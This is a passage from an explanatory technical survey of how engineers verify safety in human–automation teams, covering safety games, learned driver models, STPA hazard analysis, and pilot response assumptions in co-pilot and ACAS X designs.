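An engineer who doesn't trust any probabilities can instead look for a co-pilot strategy that works whatever the human does. The model is then a *safety game*, in which the co-pilot chooses some moves and the human and the environment choose the rest. The co-pilot wins if no unsafe state is ever reached, and a strategy that guarantees this against every choice the others can make is a *winning strategy*. The game considers the worst choice at every turn because it makes no assumption about which choices are likely, not because it assumes the human wants to crash.

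A small game about following distance shows how an algorithm finds such a strategy. The gap between two cars is a whole number of car lengths, and 0 is a crash. In each round the human may shorten the gap by up to 1, and then the co-pilot may brake and lengthen it by 1. The algorithm works backwards from the crash:

1. A gap of 0 is lost.
2. If it is the human's turn and the gap is 1, the human can shorten it to 0, so this state is lost too.
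3. If it is the human's turn and the gap is 2, the human can shorten it only to 1, and the co-pilot can restore it to 2. This state is not lost.

No further states are lost, so the co-pilot wins from any gap of 2 or more. It wins by braking whenever the human leaves it with a gap of 1.

If the human can shorten the gap by 2 car lengths in each round, the co-pilot loses from every starting point, because the gap can shrink by a net one car length per round. The algorithm would report that no winning strategy exists. With stronger brakes that restore 2 car lengths, the co-pilot would win from any gap of 3 or more. Engineers can therefore learn what the co-pilot must be able to do before anyone builds it.

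The worst case can be too pessimistic. Feng and colleagues also built a game in which the operator may choose any road, but an operator with complete freedom could send the aircraft round in a loop forever. They therefore assumed that the operator leaves some choices to the aircraft, with a fixed probability. Their game has both free choices and chance, which makes it a *stochastic game*.

Feng and colleagues also describe a compromise between fixed probabilities and complete freedom. Suppose the operator can choose among roads X, Y and Z. Each possible habit, such as choosing X half the time and Y the other half, is a point in a triangle whose corners are "always X", "always Y" and "always Z". The MDP covers one point, and the unrestricted game covers the whole triangle. An engineer can choose a region in between, which they call an *admissible operating region*. A larger region covers more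 operators, but the co-pilot can guarantee less. If the guarantee is too weak, the analysis can identify which corner of the region is responsible, and researchers can study whether operators ever behave that way.

### Learning a driver from a simulation

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, combine a safety game with a human model from a cognitive architecture. (HCPS stands for "human-centred cyber-physical systems".) Their driver follows another car along a single-lane road and must keep a safe distance while the car ahead changes speed. The driver is an ACT-R simulation that reads the time headway and adjusts the car's acceleration:

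change in acceleration = k₁ × (change in headway) + k₂ × (headway − preferred headway) × (time elapsed)

This driver speeds up when the headway is growing or longer than preferred, and slows down when it is shrinking or too short. The constants k₁ and k₂ set the strength of each reaction.

A game solver cannot use the simulation directly, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues replaced it with a small state machine. They built it by *automata learning*, in which an algorithm works out how a system behaves by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. They used L*, an algorithm from 1987, which treats two input sequences as leading to the same state if the system would respond identically to any further inputs.

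For example, a simulated pilot might ignore the first alert, answer the second, ignore the third and so on. The learner sends one alert and gets no answer. It starts again, sends two alerts, and gets an answer to the second. The pilot responds differently after one alert than after none, so the learner needs a separate state for each case. After two alerts, the pilot ignores the next one, as at the start, so the learner treats these two cases as the same state. It proposes a machine with two states and tests it against the simulation. If the results differ in any test, the learner adds that test to its records and tries again.

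For the driver, the inputs were four levels of time headway. The outputs were the chosen acceleration and the production rules that fired, such as "attend", "read" and "encode". The driver's response also depended on earlier inputs. When level 1 came first, the driver left the acceleration at 0, but when it followed level 2, the driver chose −3. The learned machine had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each headway level in each state.

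Hajnorouzi and colleagues prefer this kind of learning to collecting driving records because the learner can generate situations that rarely occur on the road. However, the learned machine can only approximate the simulation. L* requires a check that the machine is correct, and the researchers used random tests because nobody can test every possible sequence of inputs. If the simulated pilot above permanently stopped responding after the twentieth alert, tests with fewer than twenty-one alerts would never reveal it.

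### The game and its three modes

The full game combines six state machines: the learned driver, the car ahead, the driver's own car, errors in the perceived headway, a scheduler, and the co-pilot, which controls only its own moves. It is a *timed game*, in which clocks limit when each move can happen and a player can pre-empt the other by acting sooner.

The co-pilot monitors the time headway and the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It compares their values one or two steps ahead with two sets of thresholds, one for warnings and a stricter one for emergencies.

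| Mode | When it applies | What the co-pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Neither measure is below its warning threshold | Accepts the driver's acceleration |
| Advisory | At least one is below its warning threshold, but neither is below its minimum | Sends a hint, and the driver checks the headway again |
| Intervention | At least one is below its minimum | Overrides the driver and keeps the acceleration between −3 and −1 |

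Hajnorouzi and colleagues give a headway of 1.5 seconds and a time to collision of 2 seconds as example limits. At 20 metres per second, a 1.5-second headway is a gap of 30 metres. A third set of thresholds determines when the situation is safe again.

There are three objectives. The driver's car must never overtake the one ahead, which on a single-lane road would mean a collision. It should also reach its destination, and the co-pilot should intervene only when there is a hazard. UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, found a winning strategy that uses the three modes as described.

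The condition the researchers gave to UPPAAL is weaker than the three objectives together. It requires the car not to overtake until it reaches the destination, but this is a *weak* "until", which also holds if the car never arrives. A car that stopped forever at a safe distance would therefore satisfy it. The condition doesn't cover unnecessary interventions, and it allows any gap above zero, so the thresholds have to keep the cars further apart. Because the researchers designed the three modes and their conditions before running the solver, the synthesis confirmed that a policy along these lines can win, but it could do little to find a different one.

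Simulation runs behaved broadly as intended, but two rows in the published extract are puzzling. In Nominal mode the car should apply the driver's acceleration, yet in these rows the driver chose −2 and 0 while the car applied 1. Perhaps the table records the two values at slightly different moments. If the difference is real, the car sometimes accelerates when the driver wants to brake, and the co-pilot records this as "safe, no action".

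### How many drivers the guarantee covers

Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe the strategy as safe under "all admissible human and environmental behaviours", but the model admits a limited range of behaviours. The learned driver is deterministic. It has 13 states, four inputs and 52 transitions, so it has exactly one response to each headway level in each state. The car ahead follows a fixed speed profile. Runs differ mainly in the error in the perceived headway, so the guarantee covers one driver who may misjudge the gap in different ways.

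That is useful, because people do misjudge gaps. But drivers also differ in their preferred gap and reaction speed, and the same driver may react normally one day and be looking at a phone the next. The learned machine includes none of this variation. Its driver also rechecks the headway whenever the co-pilot sends a hint, whereas Eiras and colleagues allowed for drivers who ignore suggestions. To address these limits, Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest learning algorithms that allow several possible responses or assign probabilities to them. The co-pilot would then have to stay safe with every driver the model allows, and it might have to intervene more often, as with Feng and colleagues' larger operating regions.

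The guarantee may still cover more drivers than the model suggests. In Intervention mode, the co-pilot brakes without the driver's help. If it always brakes early enough, the cars never collide whatever the driver does, and the human model matters only for keeping interventions rare. An engineer could check this by solving the game again with a driver who may choose any acceleration at any moment. If the co-pilot lost, the losing runs would show which behaviour it cannot handle, and researchers could look for that behaviour in real drivers.

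The plan also included correcting the learned machine by running the strategy with the full ACT-R simulation, feeding any violations back to the learner, and repeating the synthesis. Hajnorouzi and colleagues did not apply this loop in the case study, so it is unknown how much the 13-state machine leaves out. They acknowledge that the loop might never converge, and propose stopping it when performance is good enough or when successive rounds agree. They also say that tests with real people are necessary, because even a perfect copy of the simulation would repeat its mistakes about drivers.

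L* learns the order of events but not their timing, so the researchers added the timing by hand. They say their values are consistent with ACT-R's 50-millisecond cycle and the reaction delays seen in the simulation, and they hope to learn the values automatically in future. Small timing errors can matter, because if one car is closing on another at 10 metres per second, an extra half-second of delay uses up 5 metres of the gap. Experiments with real drivers may give quite different delays from the simulation.

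Finally, the solver assumes that the co-pilot can observe the full state of the game, including the driver's mental state. Hajnorouzi and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. They propose estimating the driver's mental state from signs such as gaze and facial expression, and comparing the driver's actions with the model's predictions during the drive.

The driver is easier to predict because the model is deterministic. If the co-pilot knew every headway the driver had perceived, it could follow the model's transitions to work out the driver's current state. But the modeled driver misperceives the headway, so the co-pilot can lose track of that state. A more varied driver model would make the safety guarantee more believable, but it would also make the driver's state harder to infer.

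### Translating the simulation directly

*On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2019) translates the ACT-R model directly instead of learning an approximation of it. Each production rule and each item in memory becomes a *timed automaton*, a state machine with clocks. When several rules could fire or several memories match, the model checker explores every choice. The timing comes from the architecture, so it doesn't have to be added afterwards, as it does with a learned machine.

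The translation was developed to find programming errors in psychological models. According to an earlier study of such errors, *But does it really do that?*, they are hard to detect by running a model repeatedly. These errors also matter for synthesis. If a simulated driver freezes because the programmer forgot a rule, a learning algorithm will include the freeze in the human model, and the co-pilot will prepare for it as if it were human behavior.

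The checks were fast. A model of spatial reasoning from the research literature, with about 40 rules, took 146 milliseconds, and one that adds numbers using 1,000 stored items took a little over four minutes. But deriving a strategy is harder than checking a property, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues think current synthesis algorithms can't handle a translation of a full ACT-R model. The translation is also incomplete because it assumes perfect memory. In ACT-R, a person can become unable to recall a fact they haven't used for a while, so a simulated driver might forget the car in the next lane. Langenfeld and colleagues plan to add forgetting, and expect it to make the analysis more computationally demanding.

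## Finding the hazards before proving anything

A model checker searches only the situations that somebody put into the model, whether the human model is a contract, a task or a simulated driver. Some safety researchers therefore want engineers to look for dangerous situations across the whole team before proving anything. Nancy Leveson's group at MIT and Cody Fleming's at Iowa State University have developed methods for this, and Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State simulates the team's work.

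The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. A soft touchdown in a crosswind did not activate the switches that detect weight on the wheels. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment, although no component had failed.

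An analyst could have correctly proved that the reversers never deploy in the air. The analyst might also have proved that they always deploy on the ground when the pilots ask for them, but using a model that assumes the switches close at every touchdown and so excludes landings like the one in Moscow.

Sun and Fleming (2022), in *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*, argue that an exhaustive search can't make up for a scenario missing from the model or a property that doesn't capture the hazard. They cite Leveson's view that formal verification can show only "consistency between two formal models".

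### From losses to causes

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), the Leveson group's method, treats accidents as a control problem that can arise even when every part works. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) applies STPA to an airliner in which an autonomous co-pilot replaces one of the two human pilots. The study came from Honeywell and the research institute SRI International, and was co-written by Rushby, who developed the mode confusion analysis. Its example is lowering the landing gear, which is normally the job of the pilot who isn't flying.

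The analysis has four steps:

1. The analyst lists the *losses*, outcomes that nobody will accept, and the *hazards*, states that can lead to them. Touching down with the gear up is a hazard. It can end in a crash if the pilot doesn't know about it. If the pilot notices in time, the aircraft goes around for another attempt, which costs time and money.
2. The analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what. Each *controller* sends commands, receives feedback and has a *process model*, its beliefs about the thing it controls. The pilot and the co-pilot are both controllers of the landing gear. Alves and colleagues gave them separate connections because the pilot uses manual controls and the co-pilot sends messages over a network, so their information can differ.
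3. For each command, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*, situations in which giving or withholding the command creates a hazard.
4. The analyst works out *causal scenarios* that explain why a controller might do this, and writes requirements to prevent them.

The third step uses a fixed set of prompts. Alves and colleagues supply the first entry below, and the others are illustrations.

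| Prompt | Unsafe control action for "lower the gear" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The co-pilot doesn't lower the gear before touchdown. |
| Given when unsafe | The co-pilot lowers the gear when the aircraft is flying too fast for it. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The co-pilot lowers the gear so late that it hasn't locked by touchdown. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The co-pilot stops driving the gear down before it locks. |

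For the first entry, Alves and colleagues traced a chain of causes. The co-pilot has learned to lower the gear only when certain conditions hold, such as particular sensor readings. A sensor has failed, so the conditions never appear to hold. Nobody properly tested the sensor's reliability or trained the co-pilot to handle a sensor failure. Leaving the gear up is reasonable given the readings the co-pilot receives, and its program would pass a check against its own rules.

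A large analysis produces more results than people can easily handle. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with regulators, operators and helicopter pilots to study electric air taxi flights between London and Silverstone. They found 317 unsafe control actions and ranked them, partly by expert judgement. They took 110 to the fourth step, which looks for causes, and left out the other two-thirds. Those 110 yielded 377 causal factors and 432 requirements, which they cut to 124 distinct, high-priority ones. Existing regulations, policies and procedures had gaps for 56 of these, which is useful for a regulator to know.

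### Two controllers and one aircraft

Standard STPA examines one controller's action at a time, which is awkward when two controllers share a job. For example, whether the co-pilot can safely leave the landing gear up depends on whether the pilot lowers it. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes nine *dynamics* of shared control that an analysis should consider.

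| Dynamic | Example |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Pilot and co-pilot have the same picture of what the aircraft is doing. |
| Lateral coordination | They settle between themselves who will do what. |
| Mutually closing control loops | One acts and the other checks the result. |
| Shared authority | Either can lower the gear. |
| Transfer of authority | The pilot hands the controls to the co-pilot. |
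| Dynamic authority | The co-pilot may steer in cruise but not during landing. |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The co-pilot takes command if the pilot collapses. |
| Dynamic membership | An operator on the ground joins the team. |
| Dynamic connectivity | The radio link to that operator drops out. |

Kopeikin and colleagues looked for these dynamics in 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature, from formation flying to drone swarms. They found examples of all nine, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than systems already flying. They warn that the sample isn't representative. Neogi and colleagues add that the team found most of the systems while reading the literature on teaming, which probably favours ambitious designs. The survey shows that engineers are planning systems with these dynamics, but it can't show how common such systems will be.

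The extended method, *STPA-Teaming*, is used to search for unsafe combinations of actions. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Another eight cover timing, such as one controller ending an action before the other starts one. In a handover, that order is dangerous because it briefly leaves nobody flying the aircraft.

Suppose an air taxi has an obstacle straight ahead, and both the pilot and the co-pilot can turn it left or right. Each of these four actions is either taken or not, which gives 16 combinations. Neither the pilot nor the co-pilot can turn both ways at once, so 9 combinations remain.

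| Combination | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither turns | 1 | The aircraft hits the obstacle. |
| Only one turns | 4 | The aircraft clears the obstacle. |
| Both turn the same way | 2 | The aircraft clears it, but may bank too steeply if the commands add up. |
| They turn opposite ways | 2 | The commands cancel and the aircraft hits the obstacle. |

When neither the pilot nor the co-pilot turns, there is a *gap* in authority, because each may have left the job to the other. When they turn in opposite directions, there is an *overlap*. Either turn would have been safe on its own, so an analyst who considered each controller separately could approve both.

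The analyst then asks how each combination could arise, looking first at each controller's own beliefs and then at the nine dynamics. The gap could arise if the pilot believes the co-pilot avoids obstacles automatically while the co-pilot is waiting for permission. The overlap could arise if neither can tell which way the other intends to go. The first cause calls for a clear rule about who acts, and the second calls for an announcement of the chosen direction.

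The number of combinations grows quickly. Two controllers with ten commands each have 2²⁰ combinations, over a million. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* describes an algorithm that manages this by working on abstract groups of actions and automating part of the search. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, the method found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Any second analysis may find something new, so this comparison can't establish how much of the gain came from the method.

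### Responsible for somebody else's actions

Assigning the turn to the co-pilot would close the gap, but it would give the pilot another job. Neogi and colleagues use the term *authority–responsibility mismatch* for cases where one agent is authorised to act and a different agent is responsible for the outcome. The responsible agent then has to monitor the one that acts. For example, designers have proposed an automated hover mode because electric aircraft can be hard to control when they slow from forward flight to a hover. If the mode engages by itself below a certain speed, the pilot may have to keep checking the displays to know what it is doing.

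US rules make such mismatches hard to avoid. According to Aerospace America (2026), Pritchett told a conference that pilots can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility for the safety of the flight. Most automation can't detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the pilot, so the pilot has to watch for trouble and intervene in time.

Pritchett's group used the drone delivery simulation with the failing battery to study how well such monitoring can work. In the simulated day, 5 electric vehicles flew 30 delivery missions, or 60 flights. If nobody detected the problem, the affected vehicle would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. Wherever authority and responsibility lay with different agents, the simulation generated monitoring tasks in a basic, full or extended form. The researchers measured how often each form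 detected the bad battery and how often it raised a false alarm.

No form of monitoring was perfect. Accuracy depended on the information used in each check, when the check happened, and whether the agent compared the battery with what the operation needed or with an idealised model of how the battery should behave. Monitoring also gave the agents more work and more information to exchange. When they were busy, they delayed checks until the checks were too late to help.

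The agents were simulated, so boredom can't explain the missed detections. Replacing the human with a tireless monitor wouldn't help if the monitor still lacked the right information at the right moment. An engineer who writes "notices every degraded battery" into a contract may therefore be asking for something no person or machine in that team could do.

People add difficulties of their own, though researchers disagree about how serious these are. Pritchett cites a 1951 report for the view that humans are poor monitors. Neogi and colleagues read what appears to be the same report more narrowly, as finding that humans are poor *passive* monitors. On that reading, a designer can improve monitoring by giving the pilot something to do, such as confirming each mode change, instead of taking the monitoring task away.

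### Three kinds of omission

STPA has weaknesses as a preparation for proof. Sun and Fleming point out that somebody has to translate an existing design into a control structure by hand, and the two descriptions may not match. They also think STPA gives too little help in finding causes. Their version, *STPA+*, derives the design from the hazards and uses the result as the input to model-based verification. STPA+ looks for omissions in the safety constraints, the model of the controlled process and the design of the controller.

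Safety constraints often limit what happens during a manoeuvre but leave out when it has to start or stop. For example, requiring a car to keep a safe distance while merging onto a motorway doesn't stop the driver from waiting until the lane runs out. Sun and Fleming therefore add a *must-start* window, based on the time left before the car gets too close to the end of the lane, and a *must-not-start* window, when the traffic has no safe opening. If no opening appears before the lane ends, the whole must-start window falls inside the must-not-start window, so no time to merge is safe and the design needs another option, such as stopping.

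The model of the controlled process can be wrong because its limits hold only under conditions that nobody wrote down. Sun and Fleming give the example of an air taxi descending at a fixed angle. The numbers here are invented. The aircraft can hold an angle between 4° and 12° if the battery is charged enough and the crosswind is weak. The landing site requires more than 6° to keep traffic away from a neighbouring pad, and the aircraft's design allows at most 10° at the planned payload and ground elevation. The permitted range is therefore 6° to 10°, but only while all these conditions hold. If an emergency opens the neighbouring pad, the aircraft has to descend more steeply, and a proof based on the old range no longer applies. For this reason, STPA+ requires every limit to appear with its assumptions.

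Sun and Fleming distinguish three decisions the controller makes: what is safe at the moment, what to aim for, and how to move the controls. For each, the analyst considers whether the controller might find no acceptable option, decide too late, or fail to react when a safe decision becomes unsafe. The analyst also considers delays, because a target calculated from the car's position one second ago may be wrong by the time the car responds. To handle these problems, Sun and Fleming define a standard controller design with 33 main and 12 supporting decisions, which engineers adapt to their own system.

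They expect every scenario without a component failure to be "automatically addressed" in a controller built this way. That goes well beyond the evidence in the paper, which illustrates the scenarios with short examples and leaves the 45 decisions for later work. The design also excludes errors in the controller's mathematics, on the grounds that other methods handle them. Still, writing down start times, stop times and assumptions would improve almost any formal model, even if the rest of the method doesn't work as intended.

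### What a list of hazards cannot rule out

Formal verification researchers can reply that hazard analysis doesn't solve the problem of omission, because the analyst can also miss hazards. Alves and colleagues, who favour STPA, describe it as a largely manual process that depends on the analyst's skill, knowledge and judgement. They doubt it would find every hazard of a co-pilot nobody has flown with. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) raises the further concern that STPA has no automatic protection against contradictions or invalid assumptions.

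The evidence that STPA finds more hazards than older methods is also more mixed than its supporters suggest. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causal scenarios the other methods found, and many more. But Elizebeth and colleagues cite a study of a collision avoidance system in which STPA found more software errors, while an older method that examines how each component can fail found more component failures. Nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare either method with.

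Within its model, a model checker can prove that a combination of events is impossible, which a longer list can't do. It can also find routes to a hazard that an analyst might overlook. For the radiation machine, an analyst might have listed "fires with the spreader out" as a hazard and still missed that correcting a key press could lead to it.

Neither approach deals with hazards that are missing from both the analyst's list and the model. Neogi and colleagues accept that no design process will identify every hazard, and they expect people to remain the main defence against the ones that are missed.

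### Passing hazards to the model checker

The obstacle example shows how the methods can help each other. A modeller working alone might use one variable for the aircraft's turn, which would make opposite commands impossible to represent. The table of combinations reveals that the model needs two, one for the pilot's command and one for the co-pilot's. It also supplies properties to check:

G ¬(pilot = left ∧ co-pilot = right)

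G ¬(pilot = right ∧ co-pilot = left)

G (urgent → (pilot ≠ none ∨ co-pilot ≠ none))

Here "urgent" means that the obstacle is so close that somebody has to be turning. This corresponds to Sun and Fleming's must-start window.

Suppose the engineer tells the co-pilot to turn left when the situation becomes urgent, unless the pilot was already turning one step earlier. If their commands conflict, the co-pilot gives way at the next step. This sounds sensible, but if the pilot may do anything, a model checker could return this run:

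| Step | Pilot | Co-pilot | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | None, because the situation isn't urgent yet |
| 2, urgent | right | left | Overlap |
| 3, urgent | none | none | Gap |

The pilot and co-pilot start turning at the same moment, then both give way. The model checker would stop at step 2, where the overlap first violates a property. If the engineer decided to tolerate a conflict lasting one step, the checker would find the gap at step 3, when neither is turning. Requiring the pilot to hold the turn would remove the gap, but would add an assumption about the pilot. A convention that both always turn right would remove the conflict if the pilot followed it. The engineer would then have to check that two right-turn commands don't bank the aircraft too steeply.

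Several groups have built parts of this connection. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2015) takes safety requirements from the hazard analysis and verifies software against them by model checking and testing. *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis* derives a model of the controller's behaviour from the hazard analysis. It adds desired control actions to the unsafe ones so that the model also covers what the system is meant to achieve. Otherwise, a co-pilot that did nothing could satisfy many of the prohibitions.

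Formal methods can also help find hazards. *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025), a project by SoDA at Carnegie Mellon University, translates an engineer's diagrams into a formal language and searches for unsafe deviations in a controller's actions. This resembles Bolton's generated mistakes, but applies to any controller. The paper on the tool, *FASR*, demonstrates it on an aircraft braking system, and most of the nine people in a user study considered it a useful aid. The paper describes the tool's identification of unsafe actions as complete, but it can only be complete for the model the tool receives. If that model assumed that wheel switches always detect a landing, the tool would still miss the hazard behind the Moscow accident.

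Alves and colleagues recommend recording in the control structure what each party assumes about the others, so that engineers can use contracts to reason about the team. They also want to use simulations to look for problematic interactions between the pilot and the co-pilot, because people probably can't list them all.

For dangers that escape the analysis, they propose a *pervasive monitor*, a separate system that compares the state of the whole aircraft and its surroundings with models of safe flight. It would react to a dangerous state whether the pilot or the co-pilot had caused it. They bound the risk per hour by

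c₁ × F × M + c₂ × A

where F is the probability that the aircraft, including its pilot and co-pilot, gets into a potentially unsafe condition, M is the probability that the monitor misses it, and A is the probability of a false alarm. The costs of a missed danger and a false alarm are c₁ and c₂.

Alves and colleagues suggest that the monitor should miss at most one failure in ten (M ≤ 0.1), a figure they admit is arbitrary. If the target for undetected failures is one in a billion flight hours, such a monitor would allow the rest of the aircraft to fail ten times as often. False alarms matter too, since pilots who hear too many may ignore a real one. Limiting them to one per aircraft per year requires a false-alarm rate, A, of about 0.0001 per hour. The researchers call this combination demanding because a monitor cautious enough to miss few failures tends to raise more false alarms. The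 monitor's models of safe flight may also omit some dangers, and it will raise no alarm about those.

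## Whether the assumptions about the pilot hold

The approaches disagree about how much an engineer may assume about the pilot. At one extreme, Bhattacharyya and colleagues assume that the pilot answers every alert. At the other, a safety game places no restrictions on what the human does, which leaves many requirements that no co-pilot can guarantee. Li and colleagues give the general rule that a guarantee about a model holds for the real system if the assumptions behind it hold there, and should not be trusted if they fail. Assumptions about human behaviour were among the rarer kinds in the papers they surveyed, but their search excluded research on human interaction.

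### Six assumptions

| The pilot... | Example | Approaches that need it |
|---|---|---|
| notices | Sees the alert or the mode change | Task models, and any comparison of mental model and machine that relies on an indicator |
| answers | Agrees or disagrees | Contracts |
| answers in time | Responds within one step, or within five seconds | Contracts with a deadline, timed games |
| answers correctly | Agrees only if the sensor really is wrong | Task models, apart from the mistakes they generate; contracts, if they are to say anything about the aircraft's true position |
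| follows the procedure | Does the checklist in order | Task models, again apart from generated mistakes |
| remains capable | Is awake and able to think clearly | Every approach whose model has no state for an impaired pilot |

The first three assumptions build on one another, while the correctness of the pilot's answer is a separate question. A pilot normally has to notice something before answering, and has to answer at all to answer in time. Evidence that pilots miss alerts therefore counts against all three.

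Methods that predict the pilot's behavior replace these yes-or-no assumptions with probabilities or a simulated person. Their results then depend on the numbers being right. Any assumption that the pilot's misses are independent fails if the pilot is incapacitated, because the pilot then misses everything. Hazard analysis needs none of the six assumptions at the start, because it treats the failure of each one as a possible cause of an accident. An assumption can return later, for example if the analyst deals with a hazard by requiring the pilot to watch for it.

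### A pilot who says nothing

Ganeriwala and colleagues tested the second assumption by removing it. They used AMASE, an extension of AGREE that lets engineers attach *fault models* to components. A fault model describes a departure from expected behaviour that the analyst can switch on or off. Engineers normally write fault models for components such as sensors, but here the fault model applies to the pilot. When it is on, the pilot's response stays neutral even though an alert is active.

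With the fault on, two of the team's requirements failed. One requires the pilot to respond to alerts, which is exactly what the fault prevents, so its failure is not evidence about the design. Ganeriwala and colleagues suggest reconsidering that requirement if the assumption behind it changes.

The other is property 8, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues had proved from both parties' contracts. It allows an unreliable sensor to stay in use only if the pilot disagreed, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier. AMASE returned this counterexample:

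| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | 1 | 1 |
| Is it reliable? | No | No |
| Size of its error | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Sensor recommended one step earlier | 1 (set by convention) | 2 |
| Reliable sensor available one step earlier? | Yes (set by convention) | Yes |
| Silent-pilot fault | Off | On |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
| Property 8 | Holds | Fails |

At step 0, sensor 1 has just become unreliable, so the pilot doesn't have to answer yet. The co-pilot recommends sensor 2. At step 1, the pilot should answer but doesn't. The co-pilot changes sensors only if the pilot agrees, so it keeps sensor 1. None of the three exceptions applies, so the run violates the property. No shorter run could violate it, because the property always allows the first step.

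This failure shows that the co-pilot has no rule for what to do when the pilot is silent, even though it has detected the bad sensor and identified a better one. The bad sensor stays in use, just as it would if the pilot had disagreed. But the pilot may be silent because they are busy with the landing or unconscious, not because they have decided to keep the sensor.

The counterexample doesn't show how long a silence has to last before it becomes dangerous. One missed step violates property 8, so a pilot who answered at step 2 would produce the same result as one who never answered.

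### Switching after five seconds

If the pilot doesn't respond within 5 seconds, the 2025 co-pilot can switch to a reliable sensor by itself, provided the error is "within a safety threshold". Ganeriwala and colleagues ran the co-pilot in the X-Plane flight simulator, including trials with no pilot input, and report that it switched sensors when necessary. The counterexample shows why property 8 fails without the switch, but they report no new proof of the changed design, so the evidence that the switch works comes from simulation.

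The new rule may not prevent the published counterexample. The errors in that example are at levels 1 and 2, between the normal range, where the co-pilot stays quiet, and the safety range, where it always raises an alert. Elsewhere in the paper, an error "within the safety threshold" means one in the safety range, which is the most serious. If the phrase means the same in the switching rule, the co-pilot would still leave sensor 1 in use after a silence at level 1 or 2.

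A new proof looks feasible, but Property 8 would have to tolerate an unreliable sensor for 5 seconds instead of one step. After 5 seconds, the pilot has agreed, disagreed or said nothing. If the pilot agreed, the co-pilot has changed sensors. If the pilot disagreed, Property 8 already makes an exception. If the pilot said nothing, the co-pilot changes sensors by itself, as long as the error is large enough and a reliable alternative exists. The argument covers every pilot, so it needs no guarantee that the pilot will answer.

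Trying to prove the revised property would also require decisions, such as whether the timer restarts when the GPS briefly recovers. If it does, and the GPS alternates between 4 seconds unreliable and 1 second reliable, the co-pilot never switches. The aircraft then relies on a bad sensor for most of the approach without violating the revised property. A few simulator trials could easily miss that case.

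The switch also changes who is in charge. Ganeriwala and colleagues write that the pilot keeps ultimate authority, but for serious errors the pilot now has only a veto that expires after 5 seconds. A pilot who needs 6 seconds to look out of the window and decide that the GPS was right is too late to use it. The safety property of the two-sensor toy model, that the co-pilot never uses the Lidar without the pilot's agreement, would be false for this design.

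### What a late response costs

The size of a one-step delay is undefined until it is related to the aircraft's motion. Researchers have related the two for ACAS X, an FAA collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It is designed to prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

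Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, base their assumptions about the pilot on the system's specification. They assume that the pilot responds to a first advisory within 5 seconds and accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity (g/4) or more. If the system strengthens the advisory, they assume that the pilot responds within 3 seconds and accelerates at g/3.

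Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. At g/4, or about 8.04 feet per second squared, reaching that rate takes 3.1 seconds and costs about 39 feet compared with reaching it instantly. If the pilot responds after δ seconds, the height gained t seconds after the advisory is

25 × (t − δ) − 25² / (2 × 8.04) ≈ 25 × (t − δ) − 39

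This gives the first row below for t = 25. The second row is for an aircraft that was already descending at 1,500 feet per minute and kept doing so until the pilot responded.

| When the advisory arrives | Height after 25 s, 5 s delay | Height after 25 s, 10 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| Level flight | 461 ft higher | 336 ft higher |
| Descending at 1,500 ft/min | 220 ft higher | 30 ft lower |

The extra 5 seconds leave an aircraft in level flight 125 feet lower than it would otherwise be, which is more than the 100 feet that separate a near miss from a safe pass. They leave the descending aircraft 250 feet lower than it would otherwise be, and lower than it started, even though the pilot eventually complied.

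With 25 seconds of warning, both pilots in level flight would still clear an aircraft at their original height, but the difference in their delays matters when the warning is short. Gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds after the pilot responds, so a pilot with a 5-second delay needs 10.6 seconds of warning and one with a 10-second delay needs 15.6. A 12-second warning would be enough only for the first pilot.

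Jeannin and colleagues proved a theorem about such delays. For each advisory they calculated a *safe region*, the positions of the other aircraft from which no near collision can follow if the pilot complies. Until the delay runs out, the pilot in their model may accelerate up or down, within a limit that is usually g/2. An aircraft that was flying level could therefore be 200 feet lower and descending at 4,800 feet per minute when the pilot starts to climb, and the safe region allows for this. The proof assumes that the pilot complies after the delay and that the other aircraft keeps a straight course and a constant vertical speed.

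The delay appears in the proof as a symbol, so the theorem holds for whatever value an engineer enters. A longer delay makes the safe region smaller, so the system has to warn earlier. When Jeannin and colleagues first showed their results to the designers of ACAS X, the designers objected that the test was too strict because it rejected mild early advisories that the system could correct later. Jeannin and colleagues responded by defining a *safeable* advisory as one that is already safe or that a later advisory can still make safe. Pilots get fewer interruptions this way, but safety may then depend on a pilot responding to a second advisory while still dealing with the first, and doing so within the shorter delay if the second advisory strengthens the first.

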